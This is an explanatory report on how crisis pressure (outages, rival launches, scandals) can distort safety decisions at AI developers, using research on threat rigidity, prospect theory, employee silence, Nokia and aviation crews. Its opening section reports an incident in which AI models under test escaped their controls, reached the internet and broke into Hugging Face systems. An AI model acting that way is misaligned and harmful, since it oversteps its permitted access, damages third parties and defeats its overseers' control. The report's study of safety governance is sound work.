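# How acute crisis pressure distorts safety decisions inside AI developers

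## Which safety decisions a crisis puts at risk

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. These models write software, answer questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. The models also sometimes do things that nobody asked for. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the incident that OpenAI called its most severe of this kind. In the summer of 2026, models under test escaped their intended controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

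People at AI developers make safety decisions all the time, mostly on ordinary working days. Occasionally they must make one in an emergency, because the service is down, a rival has just released a better model or a scandal has reached the newspapers. Research on threatened organisations gives some reason to expect worse decisions then.

### The decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide when it has tested the model enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and send the results to a group of senior employees. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached a dangerous level of capability, or ask for a deeper study, which may involve laboratory trials or weeks of probing by experts. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so there is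 always a reasonable case for another round.

Whether to release a model is a separate question from how dangerous it is, because the decision also depends on safeguards (measures that limit harm, such as misuse filters, monitoring or network isolation). A company can responsibly release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good, and can rightly hold back a less dangerous one if they are poor. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An earlier, less visible release happens when a company's own staff start using a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a distinct stage with its own testing and monitoring.

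Once a model is in use, its developer decides whether to keep each safeguard on. Developers have ordinary reasons to loosen safeguards, since filters block legitimate users by mistake, monitoring costs money, and isolation gets in researchers' way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to depart temporarily from its publicly described safeguards if it tracks and reports the noteworthy departures, generally in its next Risk Report. Those reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders might not learn that a safeguard was switched off in an emergency until months later.

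A developer may also have to decide whether to pause training, since a capable model can do damage before any customer uses it. Until recently, a training run continued unless someone stopped it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that staff should instead have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks.

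Developers also have to decide whom to tell when something has gone wrong. The options include the people affected, regulators, users, other developers and the public. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first judge whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate and contain it, and determine whether the law requires the company to report it or whether other outreach is advisable. Much of this disclosure remains voluntary. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with longer for complex ones. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists.

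### Who makes them

Most large developers have written down part of this in a frontier safety framework, the company's published rules on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require and when to halt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. These documents mostly concern catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a dispute over how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager would ordinarily fall under other rules.

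At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the safety decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or designee appoints its members and can decide without it. In OpenAI's wording, the group has no ability to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, so the arrangement may change.

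At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some board members. The board and the trust must approve the decision in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. At both companies, teams below this level do the daily work: safety teams run the tests, and security and engineering teams maintain the safeguards.

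*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the standards of older hazardous industries to AI. It recommends a named owner for each risk, board-level oversight of management, and an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have senior people answerable for risk and boards that oversee them. But a board that hears of a decision afterwards can only correct it, and the outside review of procedure that Anthropic commissions happens about once a year. When the people responsible have to make an emergency decision within hours, the only others around them may well be colleagues who answer to the same chief executive.

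### Acute crises and their clocks

An acute crisis is a sudden event that threatens an organisation's vital interests and leaves it hours to weeks to respond. The constant competition among AI developers also affects safety, but it is not an acute crisis because it is not sudden, and people can plan around it. Most safety incidents are not crises either, because they do not threaten vital interests. If a model uploads a file to the wrong place, the team concerned has a problem, but it becomes a crisis only if the company could lose something it cannot easily do without, such as its customers' trust or its licence to operate in a country.

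Crises at AI developers differ most usefully in how fast they run.

An outage lasts minutes to hours. Customers notice at once, and engineers work only to restore the service. The decision most at risk is whether to switch off or weaken a safeguard, because a filter that inspects every request can cause the outage or slow the recovery. The people on call are likely to make that decision themselves, and an advisory group that meets to read reports has little chance to take part.

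A competitor's release puts a developer under pressure for days to weeks. Nothing is broken, and the developer could in principle do nothing. The pressure can distort its judgement of whether testing is sufficient, and therefore its choice of release date. The ordinary pace of careful review matters a good deal here. Anthropic, for instance, asks outside reviewers of a Risk Report to comment within 30 days, which is reasonable for a report but very long for a company whose customers are trying a rival's product this week.

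A public scandal lasts from days to months and seldom has a single deadline. Each time a new document or witness appears, the company needs to respond within days. The first decisions at risk are those about whom to tell, but a scandal can also push a company to withdraw a product or pause training to be seen to act.

The crises can overlap, and a developer's written rules may help less than one would hope. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and leave the response to a failure underdeveloped, so developers, governments and infrastructure operators may have critical conversations for the first time during a crisis. The same problem arises within a single company if its engineers and safety staff have never discussed who may switch off a filter at three in the morning.

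### When pressure distorts a decision

Crisis pressure distorts a safety decision if the same people, with the same evidence and facing the same real consequences of delay, would not have made it without the pressure. Decisions made in a crisis are often fast and often accept more risk than usual, but neither feature makes them bad or distorted.

Suppose a developer's misuse filter fails one morning and takes the whole service down. The customers cut off include a hospital group that uses the model to sort urgent messages from patients. The engineer in charge can restore the service immediately without the filter, or wait three hours for a repair. She calls the safety lead, who knows from testing that this model gives little help to anyone planning serious harm. They restore access for identified business customers only, keep recording all requests, and set the bypass to expire after three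 hours. They decide in ten minutes and accept a risk that the company normally would not, but they could well have made the same choice in an unhurried planning exercise with the same risk to patients.

Now suppose the chief executive has joined the call and reporters are asking questions. The engineer restores access for everybody, including anonymous accounts, without phoning the safety lead. The patients did not need access restored that widely, and a week earlier the engineer would have refused to do it on the same facts. Her decision is distorted even if nobody misuses the model that morning.

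Under this definition, a decision can be mistaken or reflect bad priorities without being distorted. A company that calmly puts revenue before safety, for example, decides badly but without distortion. Any revenue it would actually lose by waiting is a real cost of delay. Learning from a crisis is not distortion either, because the test compares decisions made on the same evidence, including anything the crisis revealed. Pressure can also distort decisions towards caution, as when a frightened company shuts down a service that people depend on and that it has no good reason to think dangerous.

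OpenAI made a fast and cautious decision about its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for hacking ability. The test results had come in over a few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

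The later tests support the early caution, but they do not show that pressure played no part in it. The pause came shortly after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and the Astra results together as signs of growing risk. Axios reported that OpenAI stressed its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot check that claim, because it depends on what the company would have done without the crisis. It may be true, and the breach was in any case evidence about the models as well as a source of pressure.

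### What outsiders can know

The same difficulty affects almost every case. Applying the test requires knowing what the deciders knew, what they expected to lose by delaying and what they would otherwise have done, but developers seldom publish their internal deliberations, though they publish more than they used to. Anthropic's Risk Reports include some of the company's reasoning for continuing development and deployment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* contrasts them with system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model, which are narrower in content. The public versions of the Risk Reports may still omit trade secrets, legally restricted material and details that could help an attacker. They are also the company's own account, finished after the decision. Incidents can also become public late. The earliest of the six that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from the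 previous October, although that gap alone does not establish when the company learned of it.

Leaks supply some of the missing evidence, but they are biased, because people talk to reporters when they have lost an argument or think something is wrong, while a team that handled a crisis sensibly has nothing to report. Even simple facts can stay in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained. Better evidence may come from embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four such organisations in November 2026, too recently for them to have much of a record.

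Public cases can show that a developer made a questionable decision under pressure, but much less often that the pressure caused it. They are also a poor guide to how often this happens. Since we can't observe what the same people would have decided without the pressure, the closest substitutes are a rule they wrote beforehand, their decision in a similar case during a calm month, and a reversal after the pressure lifted, though a reversal may also reflect new evidence.

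Because single cases are so hard to interpret, much depends on research into pressure in other settings, which suggests three mechanisms. First, threatened people and organisations use less information, concentrate control and fall back on familiar responses, a tendency known as threat rigidity. Second, employees who see a danger stay silent, or speak up and are ignored. Third, a deadline can shift the burden of proof, so that people who want to take a step no longer have to show that it is safe, and those who doubt its safety must prove the danger instead.

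## How threat narrows attention and concentrates control

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton built the theory of threat rigidity from earlier research on stressed individuals, close-knit groups and organisations in crisis. They collected no new data, and they were more careful in saying when rigidity does harm than many who cite them.

### From threat to habit

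When people believe that something is about to harm their vital interests, or those of their group or organisation, they take in less information because they attend to fewer things and hear from fewer sources. Influence over decisions also shifts to fewer, more senior people. Both changes favour the dominant response, which is whatever a person or organisation does best and most often. People who look at only part of a situation are more likely to mistake it for one they have met before, and the colleagues who could correct them now have less influence.

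When an AI developer's service fails, the theory predicts that an engineer will watch the error graph closely, overlook something odd in the logs, and try the repair that worked last time. The evidence for the theory's predictions about individuals comes largely from experiments on stress in the 1940s and 1950s.

If a team's members blame a threat on something outside the group and believe they can beat it, Staw and colleagues expect them to rally behind their leader, press one another to agree and ignore unusual proposals. This may well feel like good teamwork to the people involved. But if the members blame their own failings or think they will lose, Staw and colleagues expect the group to lose cohesion, its leader's position to weaken, people to begin dissenting and control to loosen. Later writers often forget this half of the theory, though it matters a good deal for a company that caused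 its own crisis.

Staw and colleagues describe a "mechanistic shift" in whole organisations. *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) summarises it as centralising control, conserving resources, restricting the flow of information and relying on well-practised routines. The engineer's company might cancel its wider meetings, move decisions to a small group around the chief executive, and follow the plan from its last outage.

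These three levels look similar, but reasoning from one to another relies on analogy. The older studies defined threat and control in overlapping but not identical ways, and Staw and colleagues admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. An experiment showing that frightened students overlook things does not establish that a company under threat does too, because a company can assign someone to look for what others miss.

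Rigidity is sometimes the right response. An engineer who has reversed many faulty software updates should reverse the next one without calling a meeting. Staw and colleagues expected familiar responses to work when conditions change gradually, but to make matters worse when conditions change so radically that past experience no longer applies. They thought rigidity increased both an organisation's chance of surviving and its chance of collapse. In *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, Plotnick and Turoff (2014) reviewed the later literature for emergency managers and similarly concluded that learned responses can work, but are often the wrong ones in a large, new and unforeseen threat.

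AI developers face both familiar and unfamiliar threats, sometimes on the same day. An overloaded server is a familiar problem, but the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was new to everyone. The danger is greatest when a new problem resembles an old one, because the habitual response then seems to be based on relevant experience.

### Tests on small groups

Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, used groups playing a management game to test the theory that threat narrows attention and concentrates control. Threatened groups used less information, as the theory predicts, but they did not concentrate control. If that is right, a developer that keeps its decisions widely shared during a crisis could still make them on too little evidence.

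Threat also has to be separated from uncertainty, because the two usually occur together in a crisis but give a group different reasons to reorganise. People in immediate danger may want one person to give the orders, but if they do not understand what is happening, they have good reason to ask everybody. Argote, Turner and Fichman (1989) studied how threat and uncertainty affect the structure and performance of groups in *To centralize or not to centralize*.

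*Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) reports the clearest result against centralisation. Driskell and Salas recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school and told each that he would work in a team of two. The partner, shown on a video screen, was a recording. Some students saw Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others saw Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

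Half of the experimental conditions were stressful. In these, the experimenters told students that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task. They used no gas, but they fitted the room with warning signs and exhaust vents to make the threat believable. They also told each student that only his own final score would count for the team.

Each student looked at 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns and decided which pattern in each pair contained more white. Neither answer was clearly right. The student chose, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final decision. On most trials the experimenters made the partner disagree, so they could count how often the student stuck to his own answer.

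Students paired with the lieutenant kept their own answer 57% of the time without stress and 41% under stress. Students who outranked their partner showed a similar drop, from 73% to about 60%. If stress concentrated authority, these higher-ranking students should have kept their own answer more often under stress.

Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Driskell and Salas cite one from 1958 in which group members accepted more of their leader's suggestions during a crisis, and another from 1955 in which groups of four asked for one another's opinions more often under stress and competed less for leadership. Studies of military teams found that under stress members deferred more to their leaders, but leaders also sought more advice. Most of these studies found that juniors defer more under stress, but they differ on how seniors respond.

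The Navy result should reassure us only a little. A student who adopted his partner's guess about a checkerboard had no evidence to examine. Driskell and Salas suggest that their subjects may have wanted to check their judgement against somebody else's, or to share the responsibility. A chief executive who asks two trusted colleagues during a crisis whether they all agree may want the same things, without learning anything new about the model.

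Driskell and Salas doubted that their result would carry over to large organisations. In a team of two, the partner is the only available source of information, whereas the leader of a large organisation has many sources and may rely on a few trusted subordinates. The stress in their experiment was also unusual, because performing well would not have prevented the tear gas. In an outage or a flight emergency, the threat ends when the team solves the problem.

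Other experiments measured the quality of decisions. They grew out of research on groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's idea that close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Staw and colleagues had noticed that every case Janis used to build his theory involved an external threat, so threat rather than closeness might have caused the poor decisions. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues varied both, using group labels to make members feel like a unit and threatening their self-esteem. Groups exposed to both made poor decisions. In a later experiment, groups in the same position did better if the researchers had given them an excuse for failing in advance, which suggests that the members had been protecting their self-image.

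*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports a similar effect in a simulated conflict between groups over values and scarce resources. Groups solved problems less well after a large rise in perceived threat, whether their cohesion had risen or stayed the same. Groups with high and rising cohesion also got worse, regardless of how much the threat had grown. Threat seems to impair problem solving by itself, but so can cohesion, so Staw and colleagues were only partly right to shift the blame from cohesion to threat.

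### Managers after two global shocks

The 2008 financial crisis provided something close to an experiment on how companies respond to threat. *Tightening the leash after a threat* (Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis, 2019) compared ratings of managers from 2007 with ratings from 2009. The ratings came from surveys that a consulting firm had collected before management training courses, covering more than 20,000 managers in 980 organisations across 36 countries. On average, five subordinates rated each manager on directive leadership, meaning how far the manager makes the decisions and expects others to follow instructions.

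Directive leadership rose, as the theory predicts, but only by about 0.04 points on a six-point scale after adjustment for differences between the managers. Managers ordinarily differ from one another by about 0.7 points, so an employee would have been unlikely to notice. The rise was still unusual, because the average year-to-year change between 2005 and 2014 was 0.014 points. It had faded by 2010. Participative leadership, in which managers share decisions, did not change.

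The detailed results give the theory mixed support. The rise was larger in countries where people readily accept hierarchy, which fits the idea that managers fall back on what they already know. It was also larger in manufacturing, which the collapse of world trade hit hard, but that difference disappeared among the 114 organisations surveyed in both years. Neither financial companies nor companies in the countries with the deepest recessions showed the extra increase that Stoker and colleagues expected. The crisis affected everybody, so the study had no unaffected comparison group, and most of the managers rated in 2009 had not been rated in 2007.

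The same researchers studied the question again during the pandemic, using monthly data. *The pandemic that shocked managers across the world* (Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, 2022) found that directive leadership rose by about 0.09 points between March and June 2020, again on a six-point scale, and rose more in countries with more deaths from COVID-19. But managers did not become more directive in sectors where more than half of the jobs could be done from home, as most software jobs can. Over the whole period from March to December, directive leadership did not rise overall, and managers had become more participative.

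The timing is the useful part of these results for understanding an acute crisis. Managers may tighten control for some weeks and then relax it. If they do, a survey taken a year later would miss most of the effect. The averages could also hide a few managers who changed a lot. However, neither study measured decisions, and a manager who gives clearer orders during an emergency may be doing the job well. Some organisations also respond in the opposite way. Stoker and colleagues cite work by Aghion and others, who found that the companies hit harder by the financial crisis had decentralised more.

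Evidence from technology companies concerns slower threats. Amabile and Conti surveyed 754 employees of an electronics company with over 30,000 staff before, during and after it cut its workforce. Employees rated the creativity of their work at 2.73 on average before the cuts and 2.35 in the middle of them. Five months after the cuts were due to finish, their ratings of productivity had recovered but their ratings of creativity had not. A threatened company may therefore become worse at thinking of new ideas while its managers see that familiar work is still getting done. But the study offers little evidence about a crisis that lasts a week, because these employees feared for their jobs for two years and different people answered each round of the survey.

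Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, report that companies at risk of losing knowledge became less flexible in their research and development. They used a natural experiment and followed companies over time, which is a better design than most. AI developers always face this threat because their researchers can take what they know to a rival.

### A popular theory, loosely used

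In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on threat rigidity for the *Journal of Management*. They found that the theory was popular but little developed, and that scholars often used it without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments. They asked researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity, identify when it occurs, and use better methods to track its effects over time and between levels.

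Some studies apply the theory loosely. *Managerial autism*, by Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, examines five young, fast-growing Australian companies and summarises the theory as predicting a conservative response to any threat, internal or external. That summary omits the reversal that Staw and colleagues expected when a group blames itself. The study also notes that rigid management can help cause a crisis as well as result from one. Other studies count it as support when a threatened organisation becomes more centralised or conservative, without checking whether its members also used less information. Few show the whole chain from threat to habit.

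There is reasonably good evidence for the theory's claims that threat can narrow what people consider and make juniors more deferential. The evidence that threat concentrates control is weaker. This effect appears in some experiments but not others, and when it appears among real managers it is small and brief. None of these studies examined an AI developer, and almost none examined organisations making a decision within hours or days.

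### Why losses might make people gamble

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, appears to predict the opposite of rigidity. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and take more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

Suppose an AI developer is certain to lose $100 million of business if it delays a model by a month. If it releases the model now, there is an even chance that nothing goes wrong and an even chance of an accident that costs $200 million. The average loss is $100 million either way. But the second hundred million usually hurts less than the first, so an even chance of losing $200 million feels less bad than a certain loss of $100 million, and the executives gamble on releasing now.

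The choice depends on the starting point from which they measure gains and losses. If they had already written off $200 million, delay would look like a certain gain of $100 million, and release like an even chance of gaining $200 million or nothing. Most people in that position take the certain gain. The money and the risk are the same in both versions, so a company that has promised investors a specific revenue may gamble where a company with modest expectations would wait.

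*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) sets out a conflict between prospect theory and threat rigidity, which can hardly both be true of the same person at the same moment. In prospect theory, people who face a loss search more widely and consider less familiar or less socially accepted options, whereas in threat rigidity they search less and stick to routine.

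One way to reconcile prospect theory with threat rigidity is to distinguish between an organisation losing resources and losing control. Prospect theory grew out of choices about money and lives with known odds. The organisational research behind threat rigidity mostly concerned chaotic situations, in which nobody knew the odds or could control the outcome. George and colleagues therefore propose that people take unconventional risks when they expect to lose resources, and fall back on conventional behaviour when they feel they are losing control. Their theoretical paper illustrates the proposal with earlier cases, such as a university system that adopted an unusual budgeting method when its state funding fell, but does not test it.

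According to Stoker and colleagues, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) found that organisations facing a likely loss acted on their external environment, while those losing control made internal changes, such as to their reporting systems and who was responsible for what.

The distinction is sensible, but confining the theory to losses of control makes it narrower than the one Staw and colleagues proposed, which counted any event with impending harmful consequences as a threat. Managers also tend to perceive the two losses together. George and colleagues report correlations of 0.50 to 0.56 between them, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall in step. When managers can't tell which loss they face, George and colleagues expect them to respond in both ways at once, perhaps by pairing a real change with a symbolic gesture in the other direction. That seems realistic, but it allows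 the combined theory to explain almost any behaviour after the fact. George and colleagues also note that under extreme uncertainty and very large losses, the predictions of prospect theory move closer to those of threat rigidity.

### Why a rushed launch fits both theories

The two theories make different predictions for different crises at an AI developer. An outage is mainly a loss of control, so engineers are likely to turn to their routines. This will usually help, because most outages resemble earlier ones.

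When a competitor releases a better model, a developer could lose customers and revenue, and it can estimate roughly how much. The reconciled theories then predict risk-taking aimed at the market, such as an early release or a price cut. But if the rival's model can do something nobody expected, executives may feel they no longer understand their own business, and rigidity becomes more likely. An internal emergency like OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 could result from either state of mind.

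Whether a scandal unites a company's staff depends largely on whom they blame. Employees who think a hostile newspaper has treated the company unfairly are likely to unite, while those who think the newspaper is right are likely to become harder to lead and may dissent more than they did before.

A rushed launch, the outcome that worries people most, fits both threat-rigidity theory and prospect theory. Many AI developers release models and updates often and reward the people who do it well. If shipping quickly is what a company does best and most often, it is the company's dominant response, and threat-rigidity theory predicts that the company will do more of it under threat. Rigidity can therefore involve a lot of activity. Prospect theory also predicts a launch, as a gamble to avoid losing customers. Imitation doesn't distinguish the theories either, because a company that copies respected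 competitors will ship quickly if they do.

Shipping will be the dominant response in some companies and teams but not in others. Under pressure, engineers restore the service, safety researchers run another test, and lawyers advise everyone to write less down. If control moves upwards in a crisis, the habits of the few people at the top matter most, and a chief executive who rose by launching products has different habits from one who rose by running experiments. Caution can also become a habit, since a company that has paused before presumably finds it easier to pause again. OpenAI's pause on Astra and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that it can respond in ways other than shipping.

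The theories make different predictions only when the habitual option is not the risky one. The table gives these predictions in their simplest form.

| What to observe | If threat rigidity is at work | If people are gambling to avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that habitually releases in slow stages | It keeps to the stages | It skips them |
| The kind of launch | The usual kind, with less thought | Possibly a kind it has never tried |
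| Options considered before deciding | Fewer than in a calm month | As many or more, including unfamiliar ones |
| People consulted | Fewer, and more senior | No particular change |
| Effect of already being ahead of its revenue target | Little, if it still feels out of control | Less appetite for risk |

The case in the first row would be the most informative. Suppose two developers lose customers to the same rival in the same week. One normally limits a new model to a small group of users for the first month, and the other normally releases to everybody at once. Habit would be a good explanation of the slow developer's response if it kept the month of limited access even though the reason for it had gone or it was losing customers it could safely serve, and a poor explanation if it abandoned the month. The comparison would be imperfect because companies with different habits also differ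 in other ways.

Internal records would help more. A decision memo lists the options people considered, calendars show who attended the meeting, and document logs show which test results anyone opened. An embedded assessor could compare these with the records of a similar release in a quiet month. Formal authority would be a bad guide. At OpenAI the chief executive or a designee already makes the safety decisions, so control could tighten through a change in whom that person consults first, without any change in who signs.

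Even a clear answer would not show that crisis pressure had distorted the decision, because a company that correctly calculates how much it would lose from a month's delay might hurry just as much in calmer circumstances.

The answer still matters because the two problems call for different remedies. Executives who have stopped taking in information need someone to show them the missing test result, and perhaps a larger meeting. Executives who are gambling to avoid a loss may have read the result carefully and decided to take the chance, so more information will not help them much. They need a risk limit that they agreed to before they faced a loss.

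## Why people who see a danger stay silent or go unheard

An executive who has stopped looking for information can still get it from someone else, such as an engineer who notices something odd in the logs, but only if the engineer mentions it and the executive takes it in. Researchers call speaking up about a perceived danger in order to prevent harm "safety voice", and they call the way people with authority respond "safety listening". "Employee silence" means withholding a concern or relevant information from people who could act on it.

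Researchers have mostly studied silence in ordinary working life, but this section is about the additional silence that crisis pressure causes. If an engineer would also have kept quiet in a calm month, her company has a problem, but crisis pressure has not distorted its decision.

### Fear, futility and unspoken rules

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) treats silence as a feature of whole organisations rather than of timid individuals. Employees compare experiences, watch what happens to colleagues who complain, and gradually form a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. A newcomer can pick up this belief without seeing a manager punish anyone. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* adds that employees who cannot voice concerns feel they lack control, and may withdraw or leave.

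People who stay silent out of fear need a different remedy from people who think speaking up is futile. A confidential channel may help an engineer who fears for her job, but not one who thinks nobody will read the message.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about concerns they had kept from their bosses. The employees were part-time MBA students working in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Psych Safety's summary of the study reports that 34 of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often withheld concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned.

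The 85% figure doesn't measure how often people stay silent, and 40 part-time business students may not be typical employees. But the subject they avoided most is awkward to raise at an AI developer, where "this model needs more testing" can easily sound like "your team tested it badly".

James Detert and Amy Edmondson argued in 2011 that much self-censorship follows unspoken rules that people rarely examine. Employees assume that a boss will take criticism of a plan personally, and that they need solid data or a solution before they speak. They think they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and they expect speaking up to damage their careers. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* notes that established approaches instead assume employees deliberately weigh the risks of speaking against its likely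 effect. If employees follow the rules more from habit than from calculation, a new policy promising no retaliation may change little.

A crisis makes several of these rules harder to follow. An engineer on an emergency call with her manager and the chief executive has no time to collect solid data and cannot correct her manager in private. The theory therefore implies that people will speak up less in a crisis, although Detert and Edmondson did not test this.

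Edmondson, of Harvard Business School, is best known for the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning a plan, without being humiliated or punished. Edmondson's *Dangerous Silence* describes people, mostly in high-risk industries, who saw something unsafe and were afraid to report it. Edmondson chose these stories because harm followed, so they show how silence can lead to harm but not how often it does.

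An employee can raise five concerns in a week and still hide a sixth. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan treated voice and silence as separate behaviours. They found that employees who thought they could make a difference spoke up more, while those who felt psychologically safe withheld less. Much of this evidence is correlational. If the pattern is causal, a company that makes its staff feel safe will less often learn late about concerns they had withheld, but it may not receive many more warnings until it also acts on some.

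### Two kinds of fear at Nokia

Nokia sold 49% of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, and 34% in 2010. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) tries to explain why a rich and widely admired company failed to make a phone to match the iPhone. Between 2012 and 2014, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, including several with the former chief executive. To reduce memory errors, they asked people at different levels about the same events separately and compared some accounts with internal reports, emails and notes.

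Nokia's leaders saw the threat from the iPhone. They had good specifications for it about a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting. They feared competitors, and they also feared investors who might punish a bad quarter.

Middle managers were mainly afraid of their superiors and of colleagues in other units. Many had seen or heard about senior managers shouting at subordinates, and one executive had pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off. Reorganisations forced people to reapply for jobs at the company. Few middle managers worried much about Apple, whose phone lacked fast 3G data. Their own leaders added to this complacency by playing down the iPhone in public.

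The two fears made each other worse. Top managers demanded new phones quickly without revealing how serious they thought Nokia's position was. One told Vuori and Huy that he could not publicly admit that Symbian, Nokia's operating system, needed replacing, because he feared for its sales. Middle managers promised to meet many deadlines that they privately thought were impossible. One software manager who objected recalled that somebody else always said yes, and that the company then gave the objector less to manage.

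People softened bad news as they passed it up the hierarchy. One middle manager recalled a supervisor telling a subordinate to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better, then presenting the chart to more senior executives. Others hid poor usability test results or built demonstrations that faked progress. A software unit that expected to be late would wait for another unit to admit a delay first, then take an extra six weeks. According to one top manager, phones came out a year or two late, but people always described them as one or two months from completion. So nobody started the larger improvements that would have taken six months.

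This account challenges threat-rigidity theory. Vuori and Huy point out that the theory expects everyone in an organisation to perceive a threat in much the same way, whereas people at Nokia were afraid of different things. They also argue that the leaders kept to their course because the reports they received indicated that it was working, not because fear had narrowed their thinking. Someone who studied only the executives' decisions could easily mistake this for rigidity.

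Silence was only part of the problem at Nokia. Software managers often raised their concerns, but the executives kept pressing and the managers gave in. One top manager defended his preference for colleagues who offered a clear plan: "Of course you listen to those people more, especially in a crisis." A veteran software leader, who had earned millions of euros at the company and was less afraid than most, confronted the executives and was sidelined.

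One weakness of the study is that managers explaining a famous failure have reason to blame a climate of fear rather than their own judgement. Vuori and Huy sent their findings to 331 people who had been managers at the time. Of the 37 who replied in writing, 34 confirmed the main points, but most of the 331 did not reply. The events also took five years, so they are better evidence of how silence builds up under sustained competition than of what happens in a week-long crisis.

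Nokia's leaders also knew too little about software to notice that their subordinates were misleading them. Vuori and Huy suggest that Steve Jobs frightened Apple's middle managers too, but understood the iPhone well enough that they could not deceive him about it. Executives at AI developers may often be more like Jobs in this respect. But people under threat tend to look at less information, so even an executive who could interpret a test result may not read it.

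### In moments of danger

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a single European airline about occasions when they could have spoken up about safety. They reported staying silent half the time. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that collects material on aviation safety, gives the study's figures by role. Captains said they spoke up 87% of the time, flight attendants 58%, first officers 31%, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, 28%.

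Crew members also recalled a specific time they had stayed silent and gave their reasons, often more than one. The table lists five of these reasons and shows how many people in each role mentioned each one.

| Reason for silence | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
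| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |

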